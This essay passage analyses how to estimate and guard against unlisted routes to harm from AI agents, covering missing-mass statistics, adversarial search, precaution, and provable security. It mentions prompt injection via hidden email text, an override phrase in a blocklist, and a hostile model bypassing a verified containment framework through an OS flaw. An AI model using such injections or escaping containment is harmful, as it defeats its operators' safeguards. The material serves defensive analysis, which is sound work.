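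Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, cite a proof that the errors in estimates like the 1.2% average out to at most 1/n in either direction, which is 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 tests. Individual estimates vary more. They show that the mean squared error is at most about 0.618/n, whatever the true probabilities are, so the typical error for 1,000 tests could be as large as 2.5 percentage points, about twice the estimate. No method could guarantee a typical error below about 1.6 points in every case.

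These limits come from unfavourable cases, such as one with slightly more types than tests and all the types equally probable. Most tests of a working system show no failure at all, which makes the estimate better. For large n, Rajaraman and colleagues give the mean squared error as approximately

(1/n) × [2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)],

where f₁ and f₂ are the expected numbers of types that appear once and twice. With 12 types seen once and, say, five seen twice, the typical error is about half a percentage point. A guarantee is harder to get. They also quote a bound that holds with any chosen probability for any distribution, but at 95% and 1,000 tests it allows an error of more than 200 percentage points, so it is useless. Even a million tests would bring it down only to about 11 points.

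The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. Suppose the thousand tests produced 60 failures. If the testers classify failures by their exact wording, all 60 may be unique, which would raise the estimate from 1.2% to 6%. If they put every failure in one class, the estimate falls to zero. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in recordings from wearable motion sensors. The recordings fell into 14 kinds when sorted by activity alone and 78 when also sorted by tilt and intensity of movement, and the finer sorting left a larger share of them in kinds with few examples. With still finer sorting, about 95% belonged to kinds with fewer than five. Testers should therefore decide on the types before they see the results, and preferably put two failures in the same type only if one repair would fix both.

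The method assumes that test cases are drawn independently and at random from the conditions of use, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. If the firm tests its agent on a random sample of last year's ordinary email, it learns how often ordinary email will produce a new failure. It learns very little about how often the fraudster's emails will, because they don't come from the population it sampled.

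### What a clean run of tests rules out

If none of the thousand tests fails, the Good-Turing estimate of new failures is zero, which nobody should take literally. Statisticians use the *rule of three* instead. It follows in a few lines:

1. If each test fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n.
2. Find the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance: (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
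3. Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
4. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

After 1,000 clean tests, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. This means that if the rate were any higher, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.3%. To say that, they would also need to know how probable each failure rate was before the tests.

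This bound covers failures by routes nobody has listed, because the testers count only whether a test failed and don't need to know how. It is the best reply to the claim that nothing can be known about the safety of a system with endless ways to fail. But the testers need to notice each failure. If they would notice only half, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

If separate bounds for many kinds of event must all hold at once, each bound has to be wider. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) gives the example of a health survey that finds no cases of 38 types of cancer. That result doesn't mean all 38 are unlikely in the population. For k kinds of event, the simple method replaces 3/n with −ln(0.05/k)/n, which gives a bound of about 0.66% for each of 38 kinds in a survey of 1,000 people. Only someone who has a list of the kinds of event can use this method, though the bound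 grows slowly as the list gets longer.

A rate of 0.3% may also be far too high. If the firm's agent handles 500 emails a day, that rate could mean an average of 1.5 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the firm would need three million tests without a failure. If the failure would be catastrophic, the firm can't risk causing even one in a test.

### When someone is searching

So far the failures have come by chance. Now suppose that a fraction q of all possible attempts would work, and that an adversary makes N independent tries at random. As with the thousand independent routes earlier, the chance that at least one works is

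1 − (1 − q)^N.

If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 0.1% after a thousand tries, about 9.5% after a hundred thousand, 63% after a million, and 95% after three million. A weakness that ordinary users are very unlikely to stumble on can therefore be serious if an attacker can automate the search.

The formula uses the share of possible attempts that work, not the number that work. If one in 10^200 of Damianakis and Psounis's 10^250 possible messages worked as an attack, there would be 10^50 working attacks, more than anyone could ever list, yet a trillion random tries would have practically no chance of finding one.

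Together with the rule of three, the formula shows that a clean run of tests may reveal little about an attacker's chance of success. After n clean tests, q could still be as high as 3/n, in which case an attacker who makes n tries of the same kind has about a 95% chance of succeeding. To be confident of keeping that chance to 1%, the testers need roughly 300 clean tests for every try the attacker will make. That is feasible if the system locks people out after five attempts, but hardly feasible if the attacker can keep trying all night.

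Real attackers seldom try at random. An adaptive adversary learns from failures, so the chance of success changes from one try to the next, and the formula becomes

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_N),

where each q is the chance that the try works given that all the earlier ones failed. A lock with a six-digit code shows how large the difference can be. There are a million codes, and a thief who guesses at random has a 0.1% chance of opening the lock in a thousand tries. But if the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, the thief can settle one digit at a time and needs at most 60 tries. The number of codes and the fraction that work are the same in both cases. What matters is how much each failure reveals.

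Failed attempts can also lower the adversary's chance of eventually succeeding. If there is a 50% chance that no attempt would work, the adversary's overall chance of success can't exceed 50%, however many times they try, and each failure is slight evidence that no attempt will work. Defenders may also learn from the failures and close a working route before the adversary tries it.

Testers who learn as they go no longer sample at random, which creates a different problem. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like an ecologist's search for new species, and uses the Good-Turing estimate for the risk from flaws that testing has missed. Many testers use a fuzzer, a program that generates inputs automatically, and some fuzzers choose new inputs based on earlier results. This helps them find flaws but biases the estimate, which requires the chance of hitting each type to stay roughly constant.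 *STADS* therefore aims to measure and correct this bias. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers whose resources are similar to the tester's or smaller, and whose fuzzer is similarly efficient or less so. An attacker with a better method may find flaws that the tester had almost no chance of finding, which is also a problem in red-team tests of AI models.

### The hypothesis that it is something else

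All of these calculations need a sample or a value for q. For a system that doesn't exist yet, people have neither and can only reason about hypotheses. Philosophers of science have long worried about hypotheses nobody has thought of, and they usually account for them with a *catch-all hypothesis*, which says that none of the listed hypotheses is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a doctor who allows that a patient's symptoms may come from "some unknown disease". When researchers discover a new disease, the doctor adds it to the list, and the catch-all shrinks to the diseases still unknown.

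The doctor runs into trouble when she gets a test result. Suppose she gives disease A a 60% chance, disease B 30% and an unknown disease 10%. The result she sees occurs in 20% of patients with A and 5% of patients with B. To apply Bayes' rule, she also needs to know how often it occurs in patients with the unknown disease, and nobody can tell her. If it occurs in 1% of them, the chance of an unknown disease falls below 1%. If it occurs in 90%, the chance rises to 40%. In either case, A is now eight times as probable as B, because that comparison doesn't involve the unknown disease.

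Statisticians have disagreed about how much this matters. In a discussion that *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces, George Barnard insisted that a hypothesis must be very well defined before anyone can calculate the probability of data from it. Dennis Lindley called this a red herring. He took a probability to be conditional on the hypotheses suggested so far, and said that if somebody thinks of a brilliant new one tomorrow, "well of course we bring it in". His approach works well for choosing between diseases A and B, but it helps less with estimating the total risk from an AI system, because a probability that assumes the list is complete leaves out the unlisted routes.

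The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all always makes sense. They argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that defining "everything else" requires a universal set of possibilities from which to subtract the known ones, and that it is hard to see how anyone could have access to that set. De Canson replies in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that the case against catch-alls fails, and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can treat a new idea as a finer division of possibilities a person already had.

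Under suitable conditions, ordinary Bayesian learners who include the truth among their hypotheses will converge on it as data accumulate. But *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that a prominent method for adding hypotheses along the way loses this guarantee, and proposes a revised method that keeps a version of it.

A person can set aside some probability for a catch-all of unlisted routes to harm and still compare the listed routes with each other. The amount set aside is an input to the calculation. Someone who sets aside 90% for unlisted routes to catastrophe will probably end with a high estimate, but the 90% is an assumption that doesn't follow from the list being incomplete.

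### Beliefs when the list grows

When Columbus sailed, he could allow for reaching India or sinking, but not for finding a continent he had never heard of. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010), the economists Karni and Vierø ask how a rational person's probabilities should change after a discovery like that. In their theory, the old possibilities all lose probability in proportion to make room for the new one, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose the firm thinks its next loss has a 60% chance of coming by email and a 40% chance of coming by chat, and then it learns about malicious calendar invitations. If it gives the invitations 20%, email falls to 48% and chat to 32%. If it gives them 50%, email falls to 30% and chat to 20%, and in both cases email remains one and a half times as probable as chat.

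The theory doesn't determine whether the new possibility should get a probability of 20% or 50%. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this, and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence, but nobody can use the theory to show that unlisted routes are probable.

The same gap appears when a person expects surprises. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, describes someone drawing from an urn who expects a red ball with probability 1/2, a blue one with probability 1/4 and a new colour with probability 1/4. The person draws a green ball and must now divide the last quarter between green and the colours still unseen. Any division would preserve the old ratio of red to blue. Schipper is optimistic about the theory's future, but also wonders why people should keep their old ratios after learning that the list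 of colours they were based on was defective.

Steele and Stefánsson show that learning of a new possibility should sometimes change the ratio between the probabilities of two old ones, because the new one can bear on the evidence for them. Suppose you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. You hadn't thought of that, and it makes an affair less probable relative to an innocent friendship. Likewise, a householder who hears for the first time of a tool that opens his make of door lock should worry more about the door relative to the window.

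Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratios between the old probabilities should stay the same only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to preserve more of the theory by separating two stages, in which people first revise their picture of what is possible and then extend their beliefs to the new possibilities. He argues that the known counterexamples concern the first stage. On either view, a newly discovered route can change the estimates for routes already on the list, so an analyst who adds one may have to revise the others.

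People also know that their lists will grow. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, allow for this with a more limited catch-all that covers only the kinds of surprise a person suspects are coming. They defend Awareness Reflection, the principle that if all that will happen between now and some later time is that you become aware of more possibilities, your probability for anything now should equal the average of the probabilities you expect to have then. Suppose the firm puts the chance of a loss by an unlisted route this year at 20%. It is about to hire a reviewer, and thinks that afterwards it is equally likely to put the chance at 40% or 10%. The average is 25%, so it should already put the chance at 25%. Steele and Stefánsson argue that a bookmaker could exploit anyone who violates the principle by offering a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss.

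This principle constrains both sides in arguments about risk. A person can't consistently put the chance of disaster at 5% and also expect to raise that estimate once researchers have thought of more routes. If they expect that, 5% is already too low. Likewise, a critic who expected researchers to report ten new kinds of attack this year, and has now read about ten, has no reason to worry more just because the list is longer. Only more discoveries than expected, or worse ones, should raise the estimate.

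People still need a way to assign the catch-all a probability. Karni and Vierø (2016) model it as a belief that shows in a person's choices, which gives a way to measure the belief but not to check it. Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at past surprises. They imagine a policy-maker considering whether to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The policy-maker distrusts the unknown effects because the unforeseen effects of earlier technologies were often disruptive.

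The Good-Turing estimate makes this kind of reasoning precise, but it needs a random sample, and nobody has one for new technologies. Nielsen remembers thousands of innovations that turned out well for every one like asbestos. He and the policy-maker could both be right, since most innovations may be harmless even if the unforeseen effects of major ones are usually bad. But someone who judges superintelligent AI by the record of all innovations will assign much less probability to unlisted routes to harm than someone who judges it by the unforeseen effects of major ones, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which record to use.

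## When a mere possibility of harm is reason enough to act

The firm with the email agent can't tell how probable unlisted routes are, but it still has to decide how to protect itself. It doesn't need to show that harm is likely. A precaution is worth taking if

probability of harm × loss avoided > cost of the precaution.

Suppose the firm thinks there is a 0.1% chance that someone will use an unlisted route this year to make the agent pay out $500,000. A payment cap would prevent $400,000 of that loss, so it is worth $400 on average. If setting the cap takes an hour of staff time, at a cost of $100, the firm should do it and accept the risk that remains. Hiring someone to check every payment might prevent the whole loss, which makes it worth $500. The same 0.1% chance doesn't justify hiring that person, because it would cost $60,000.

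The firm can also calculate how likely the loss must be to justify each measure. The cap is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above 0.025%, and hiring the employee is worth it if the chance is above 12%. One manager might put the chance at 0.05% and another at 10%. Their estimates differ by a factor of 200, but both should set the cap and neither should hire. Hansson's pistol is an extreme case of the same calculation. Putting it down has no downside and the possible loss is a life, so almost any chance that it is loaded is reason enough to do so.

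Governments face the same calculation with less certain numbers. Cass Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) discusses a proposed American limit on arsenic in drinking water that would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between 5 and 112 lives a year, or about $1.8 million to $40 million per life. A regulator willing to spend $10 million to save a life would adopt the limit if it saved 112 lives a year and reject it if it saved 5.

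Measuring a large loss in money can understate how bad it is. Sunstein notes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs only $19.80 on average. If losing $500,000 would bankrupt the firm, it could reasonably spend more than $500 to avoid a 0.1% chance of that loss, but only an extraordinarily cautious firm would spend $60,000.

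### Possibilities that cancel out

The threshold needs at least a rough probability, and for a new technology people may not have one. They often argue from possibility alone, which Hansson calls a *mere possibility argument*:

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. Therefore, nobody should do A.

Enthusiasts use the same form of argument when B is good, and conclude that people should do A. Hansson took his examples from nanotechnology, where critics feared implants that control people's minds and supporters hoped for tiny devices that clear blocked arteries.

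Anyone can construct an unlimited number of arguments from the mere possibility of harm. Almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in a war, so the bare possibility of war is no reason to prefer one action to another. People also tend to consider only the possibilities that somebody has happened to raise or that suit a view they already hold. Hansson proposes two tests to correct this.

In the *test of alternative effects*, people look for an opposite effect of A that is at least as plausible and important as B. Insect-sized flying robots could carry out attacks, for example, but they could also gather intelligence, which might make war less likely. A critic may add that terrorists could use the robots too. A supporter can answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't try to settle this dispute, but by this point both sides are at least examining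 their assumptions.

The *test of alternative causes* checks whether the feared harm, or something equally bad, is just as plausible without the suspected cause. Some critics objected that nanotechnology would widen the gap between people with and without it. Almost any useful technology might do that, including whatever else the research money would pay for, so the objection doesn't count against nanotechnology in particular. A similar check gave reason to dismiss the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would destroy the Earth. Hansson points out in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* that particles with the same energy or more hit the planet from space all the time.

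The argument that nobody should build AI, because it could do harm in ways nobody has listed, fails both tests. AI could also do good in ways nobody has listed, perhaps by suggesting treatments that no doctor would have thought to try. Delay has unlisted dangers too. A pandemic might strike that better AI would have stopped, or a careless developer might overtake a careful one. People who know only that all these lists are unfinished have no reason to give one more weight than another. The argument that people must build AI quickly for its unlisted benefits also fails both tests.

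Specific knowledge about the agent can make the argument valid. The firm's bookkeeper could also fall for tricks that nobody has listed, so unlisted tricks alone are no reason to prefer her to the agent. But she can't obey white text one pixel high, because she never sees it, and 10.7% of the attacks that Zhao and colleagues tried succeeded against even the most resistant model they tested. These facts justify concern about the agent in particular, though the firm would still want to know how often fraudsters fool bookkeepers.

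An argument that fails the tests may still have a true conclusion. Hansson lets an opposite effect count against an argument even when nobody can tell which effect is more plausible. That is a fair way to reject a bare possibility as a reason to act, but it doesn't show that the good and bad effects are equal. Similarly, someone who finds a cheque in one sealed envelope and a bill in another has no reason, before seeing the amounts, to think they match.

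### The precautionary principle

Many governments have adopted some version of the *precautionary principle*, which people often summarise as "better safe than sorry". The versions differ a great deal. Under the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. The declaration leaves open which measures they should take.

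About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy-makers and environmentalists went further at the Wingspread conference in 1998. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they called for precautions against threats to health or the environment even where science had not fully established cause and effect, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 is stricter still, stating that activities should not proceed until their potential harmful effects are fully understood. Applied to AI, that standard would block every system whose routes to harm can't all be listed, however small the risk.

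Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything. He means a rule that requires governments to regulate anything that might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. A country that gives up nuclear power to avoid an accident may burn more coal, which also harms health. Since regulating and not regulating both carry risks, the rule prohibits both. Sunstein thinks it seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

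Defenders reply that hardly anyone holds the principle he attacks. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel, as summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that governments have repeatedly responded too late to real hazards, while many supposed cases of excessive precaution involved no regulation at all, or something mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. This is a good reason to favour precautions that impose little burden. It gives less support to a long halt in AI development, which would be far more burdensome than a label.

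Critics also say that the weaker versions are empty, because nobody insists on certainty before acting. Sunstein calls them a truism but thinks the truism is useful. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm leads to more research, stronger evidence to public warnings, and still stronger evidence to regulation.

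Another version uses the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This can be absurdly cautious. If one policy will produce a benefit of either 7 or 6, and another will produce either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, even if the 5 is very improbable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities.
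- The people deciding care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options have unacceptable worst outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, considers AI a prime case for maximin. The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet, because people who expect it to cure diseases care a great deal about what they would give up. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but finds it attractive in some special circumstances.

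Tokson has a better argument, which doesn't need maximin. By his account, a majority of AI experts in one survey put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He argues that people can estimate such a risk from precedents, including AI systems that pursued the wrong goal and species that humans wiped out. If 10% is roughly right, the ordinary threshold justifies very expensive precautions. But then the case for them depends on the estimate, and our inability to list every route to harm adds nothing to it.

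### Reasons to treat harm and benefit differently

Defenders of precaution say that some possible harms deserve more weight than equally plausible benefits, partly because some harms are irreversible. Irreversibility matters most when waiting would produce information. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping options open in such cases has a value of its own, now called *quasi-option value*.

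Suppose that giving the agent full control of payments would earn the firm $100,000 if the agent is safe and lose it $300,000 if it isn't, and that the firm puts the chance that it isn't safe at 20%. Going ahead now is worth

0.8 × $100,000 − 0.2 × $300,000 = $20,000

on average, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose a trial would reveal for certain whether the agent is safe, and the delay would reduce the gain to $90,000. The firm would then go ahead only if the agent were safe, which is worth 0.8 × $90,000, or $72,000. Waiting is better by $52,000.

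The advantage of waiting disappears if the firm can undo its mistake. If it could switch off an unsafe agent after losing only $10,000, going ahead now would be worth $78,000. The advantage also disappears if the firm learns nothing from the trial. Waiting would then be worth only $12,000, because the firm would face the same gamble later for a smaller gain.

People disagree about whether waiting to release AI would reveal much. In July 1974, scientists suspended some experiments with modified DNA, and they learned a good deal from the pause. By February 1975 they had agreed that the dangers were manageable, and they resumed work with safeguards. Bronwyn Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that nobody can know some outcomes of AI in advance, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns about its uses. If so, a long pause would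 leave many routes to harm unlisted, and a small, reversible release might reveal more.

Pauses can also outlast their purpose. In the early 1980s many countries permanently banned men who have sex with men from giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but Hansson found that many countries still applied one in 2020. Anyone who proposes a pause in AI development should therefore state what finding would end it.

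Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so a government that waits for better climate science can't undo what is emitted while it waits. Similarly, delaying AI could mean that some patients die before it finds a cure. The case for waiting is strongest when people could still have most of the benefits later but could never recover from the harm, as with human extinction.

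Scale is another reason for special concern. Hansson suggests giving more weight to possible harms that are new, that have no natural limit in space or time, or that disturb a complex system in balance. An insurer can set premiums for house fires because it sees thousands of them and the losses average out, which is impossible with a catastrophe that happens once.

An active opponent also matters, because fraudsters will search for unlisted ways to rob the firm. But users and companies search just as eagerly for unlisted ways to benefit from AI, so the existence of opponents doesn't show that AI's harms outweigh its benefits overall. It is a stronger reason for caution about particular uses, such as letting an agent that reads strangers' email also make payments. Refusing to use AI may not help if the danger comes from criminals who will use it anyway.

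### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can make up for any small probability, the threshold can lead to absurd results. Suppose a stranger demands $10 and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. You put the chance that he can do it at one in 10^24, so the expected number of deaths is negligible. He then raises the threat to 10^30 people, and the expected number becomes a million. Whatever probability you choose, he can name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. Yudkowsky called this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth betting on.

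Critics make the same complaint about people who fear extinction by unlisted routes, and some defenders of precaution give them reason to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument that the probability of a very large harm hardly matters as long as the harm is scientifically plausible. The plausibility requirement then has to be fairly strict to exclude the mugger.

Hansson's test of alternative effects is one answer to the mugger, since paying him might just as easily cause the deaths. Another is that bigger threats are less believable. If threatening ten times as many people makes the threat at least ten times less probable, the mugger gains nothing by raising the number.

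A simpler answer is to ignore any harm whose probability is below some cut-off, such as one in a million. The cut-off has to apply to the total probability of the harm, including the unlisted routes. Otherwise, an analyst could divide a 0.1% risk into 10,000 routes with a chance of one in ten million each and dismiss them all.

The objection also doesn't apply to most people who warn about AI. Yudkowsky thinks disaster is very probable, and the experts Tokson cites gave estimates far above one in 10^24. Brian Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, rejects rules that put a heavy burden of proof on one side and prefers to weigh probabilities and outcomes, but he still favours great caution about new and transformative technologies.

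Even for extinction, the threshold yields fairly ordinary amounts if it counts only people alive today. At $10 million for each of eight billion lives, removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $80 billion, and removing a one-in-a-trillion chance is worth $80,000. The mugger's problem returns if the calculation also includes people who might live in the future. With a quadrillion of them, removing the one-in-a-trillion chance would be worth about $10 billion, and nobody could tell whether the true chance was a thousand times smaller.

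## How security arguments cover attacks nobody has listed

If the firm could block unlisted attacks, it wouldn't need to know how probable they are. Computer security engineers often face the same problem, because they can't list every attack on a program. For some kinds of harm, they can rule out attacks nobody has thought of, but only by reasoning about the design, because experience can't show that a system is secure.

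### Why nobody can observe security

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why experience falls short. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues roughly as follows:

1. A system is secure if no attack on it will ever succeed.
2. People can observe that a system is insecure, because they can see an attack succeed. They can't observe that it is secure, because an attack may still succeed later.
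3. To refute the claim that a precaution is necessary for security, someone would have to point to a system that is secure without it.
4. Nobody can do that, because nobody can observe that any system is secure.
5. Therefore no observation can refute the claim that a precaution is necessary.

Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't refute the rule that a secure password needs at least eight characters, since somebody might guess his tomorrow. He couldn't refute a rule requiring 40 random characters either. Forty are almost certainly enough to resist guessing, but fewer might be enough too, and no observation could establish that they were. A claim that a precaution is sufficient is easier to test, because one successful attack refutes it. People have no comparable way to find out that they have taken too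 many precautions.

Security requirements only accumulate, because a new attack is a reason to add a rule but no observation is a reason to drop one. The rules can eventually become impossible to follow. For example, using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a theft at one site from affecting the others. Someone who treats this as necessary, and has 100 accounts with random 40-bit passwords, must memorise 4,525 random bits, which is equivalent to learning the first 1,362 places of pi. The passwords make up 4,000 of those bits, and remembering which password belongs to which account takes about 525 more.

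Claiming only that a precaution improves security doesn't help much, because the claim is hard to disprove. If people who take the precaution fare no better than people who don't, its defenders can compare it to lifeboats, which make no difference until the ship sinks. The attack it is meant to prevent may also be too rare to measure. If the attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers might have to follow millions of users for several years to detect any benefit.

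The same reasoning applies to the claim that an AI agent is insecure because nobody can list every attack on it. If "insecure" means that some attack will succeed eventually, then no period without a successful attack can refute the claim, however long it lasts. To make the claim testable, the person making it has to add a deadline, such as the end of next year.

*Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) recommends that security researchers state their assumptions, say what evidence would count against their claims, and look for that evidence. The firm might predict, for example, that offices with a payment cap will lose less to false invoices next year than similar offices without one. It can't test the claim that a cap is necessary against "a sufficiently motivated attacker", because someone could explain any failed attack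 by saying the attacker wasn't motivated enough. *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (Herley, 2017) similarly advises managers to try to describe what would convince them that they were wrong.

People skipped this step with password rules. In 1978 two researchers recommended that passwords include digits and special characters, assuming that users would then choose nearly random strings. Herley and van Oorschot found few attempts to check this over the next three decades, partly because sites stored passwords in a scrambled form that made them hard to study. When researchers finally measured the effect, they found that the rules hadn't worked as predicted. Another experiment showed that when people had to change their passwords, attackers who knew the old ones could easily guess many of the new ones.

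Security rules can therefore be relaxed. Researchers could test the assumption behind the password rules, so nobody had to find a provably secure password that broke them.

### Arguments that need no list

Herley accepts that people can prove that a precaution is sufficient, given assumptions about what attackers can't do. Such a proof can cover attacks nobody has listed, and engineers have several ways to build one.

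Designers can block attacks they haven't listed by allowing only named actions. Suppose a firm forbids its AI agent to act on emails that contain phrases such as "ignore your instructions". An attacker only has to find another phrase. If the firm instead lets the agent pay only its 30 regular suppliers, every request to pay a new account fails, however the attacker words it. The firm can list its suppliers, even though it can't list every attack. Mistakes are also less dangerous, because leaving an honest supplier off the list of allowed payees, or *allowlist*, delays a payment, whereas an omission from the list of forbidden phrases lets an attack through.

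Engineers can also shrink the attack surface by removing a capability. If the firm cuts off the agent's access to the bank, it loses some convenience and still has to consider what an attacker could do with the agent's other abilities, such as forwarding private messages.

A third method is to eliminate a whole class of flaw. In the programming language C, a program that sets aside room for 100 characters may write a 101st over whatever is stored next to them, and attackers can use such errors to take control of a computer. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent this, either by checking each access to memory or by rejecting programs that might make a bad one. Developers then don't have to find each error or imagine how someone might exploit it. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) reports that flaws of this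 kind make up 80% of the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit in practice. But the protection is incomplete, because Rust lets developers mark sections of code as "unsafe" and vouch for those sections themselves, and many Rust programs also rely on parts written in C. Researchers have demonstrated an attack that corrupts memory in the C part of a program and takes control through the Rust part.

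The most general method is to prove an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and stays true whatever input arrives.

### One proof for infinitely many emails

Suppose the agent can't pay anyone directly. It sends each payment request to a short, ordinary program, which works like this:

1. At the start of the day, set the total to $0.
2. When a request arrives, check that the amount is positive and that the total plus the amount is no more than $5,000.
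3. If both are true, add the amount to the total and make the payment. Otherwise, refuse.

The firm wants to be sure that the total can never exceed $5,000. The total starts at $0, which is within the limit. Suppose it is within the limit just before some request. If the program refuses the request, the total doesn't change. If the program makes the payment, the new total is the sum the program has just checked, which is no more than $5,000. Either way the total is still within the limit, so it stays there after any number of requests.

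The proof covers every possible email and every way the language model might respond. An email can only change which requests the agent sends, and the proof holds for every possible series of requests, even if a criminal built the model.

But a proof can be correct and still fail to protect the firm. Suppose the programmer forgets to check that the amount is positive. The same reasoning still shows that the total can't exceed $5,000, but an attacker could get the agent to request a payment of −$100,000. The bank ignores this request, but the program subtracts $100,000 from its total and will then approve a payment of $105,000. The firm can therefore lose 21 times its daily limit while the invariant remains true. The firm also assumes that every payment goes through the program, that the program finishes one request before it starts the next, and that nobody can alter its code. Even if all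 of this is true, a fraudster can still steal up to $5,000 a day.

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply the same idea to a whole agent framework, the software that turns a language model's output into actions. Their proof lets the model choose any action the framework offers, in any order, so the result doesn't depend on how capable or hostile the model is. They used AI to write the specification and proof for PocketFlow, a small framework, and checked them with a program called Dafny. The guarantee holds only if every outside effect passes through the verified framework. A flaw in the operating system could let the model bypass it, and they mention one in Linux that had existed for nearly a decade.

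### Proofs about a description of the system

Every such proof is about a mathematical description of a system, and that description may leave out something an attacker can use. Böhme's best example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. In 2013 a team proved that it keeps secret information from reaching programs that shouldn't have it. The proof was 200,000 lines long, for 8,700 lines of code.

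Four years later, researchers found a hardware flaw called Spectre. To save time, modern processors guess which instructions they will need next and carry them out early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the extra work slightly changes how long later operations take. An attacker who measures these delays can work out secret data. The mathematical description used in the seL4 proof left out this kind of timing, so Spectre broke the guarantee without exposing a mistake in the proof. To restore the guarantee, the team would also have to prove that timing never depends on secrets. Böhme points out that this is hard to specify because processors have so many ways of saving time.

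Written assumptions can fail too. Böhme describes a study of two security designs for small processors, both with proofs. The researchers identified nine assumptions and showed how an attacker could exploit each one.

A proof is still worth having because, as Herley and van Oorschot say, it "concentrates doubt on the assumptions", so engineers know where to look. An attacker who wants secrets from seL4 can't use a programming error that the proof rules out, and has to find something outside the mathematical description, as with Spectre.

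Böhme goes further and concludes that people must assume that any sufficiently large software system has exploitable flaws. His arguments about assumptions and descriptions support only the weaker conclusion that nobody can guarantee there are none. For the stronger one, he needs evidence about actual software, such as his example of a 2024 hacking contest where one person broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge despite years of work by their developers. That result is a good reason to expect flaws in other huge programs, but a much weaker one for a payment program a few lines long.

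### What a checker can't decide

Specifying what a proof should establish is often harder for an AI model than for conventional software. Programmers can write down what a payment program must do, but nobody has a mathematical definition of deception or bad advice. Even rules that people can state in words are hard to convert into formal ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a system in which one language model drafts formal rules and another criticises them. This could save a lot of work, but if a rule is mistranslated, proving that an agent obeys it does not show that the agent obeys the original rule.

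Even a precise rule can be impossible to enforce perfectly. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a language model can produce any text at all, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the policy is *decidable*. This means that some procedure can always determine, in a finite time, whether an output is forbidden. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on computer programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not.

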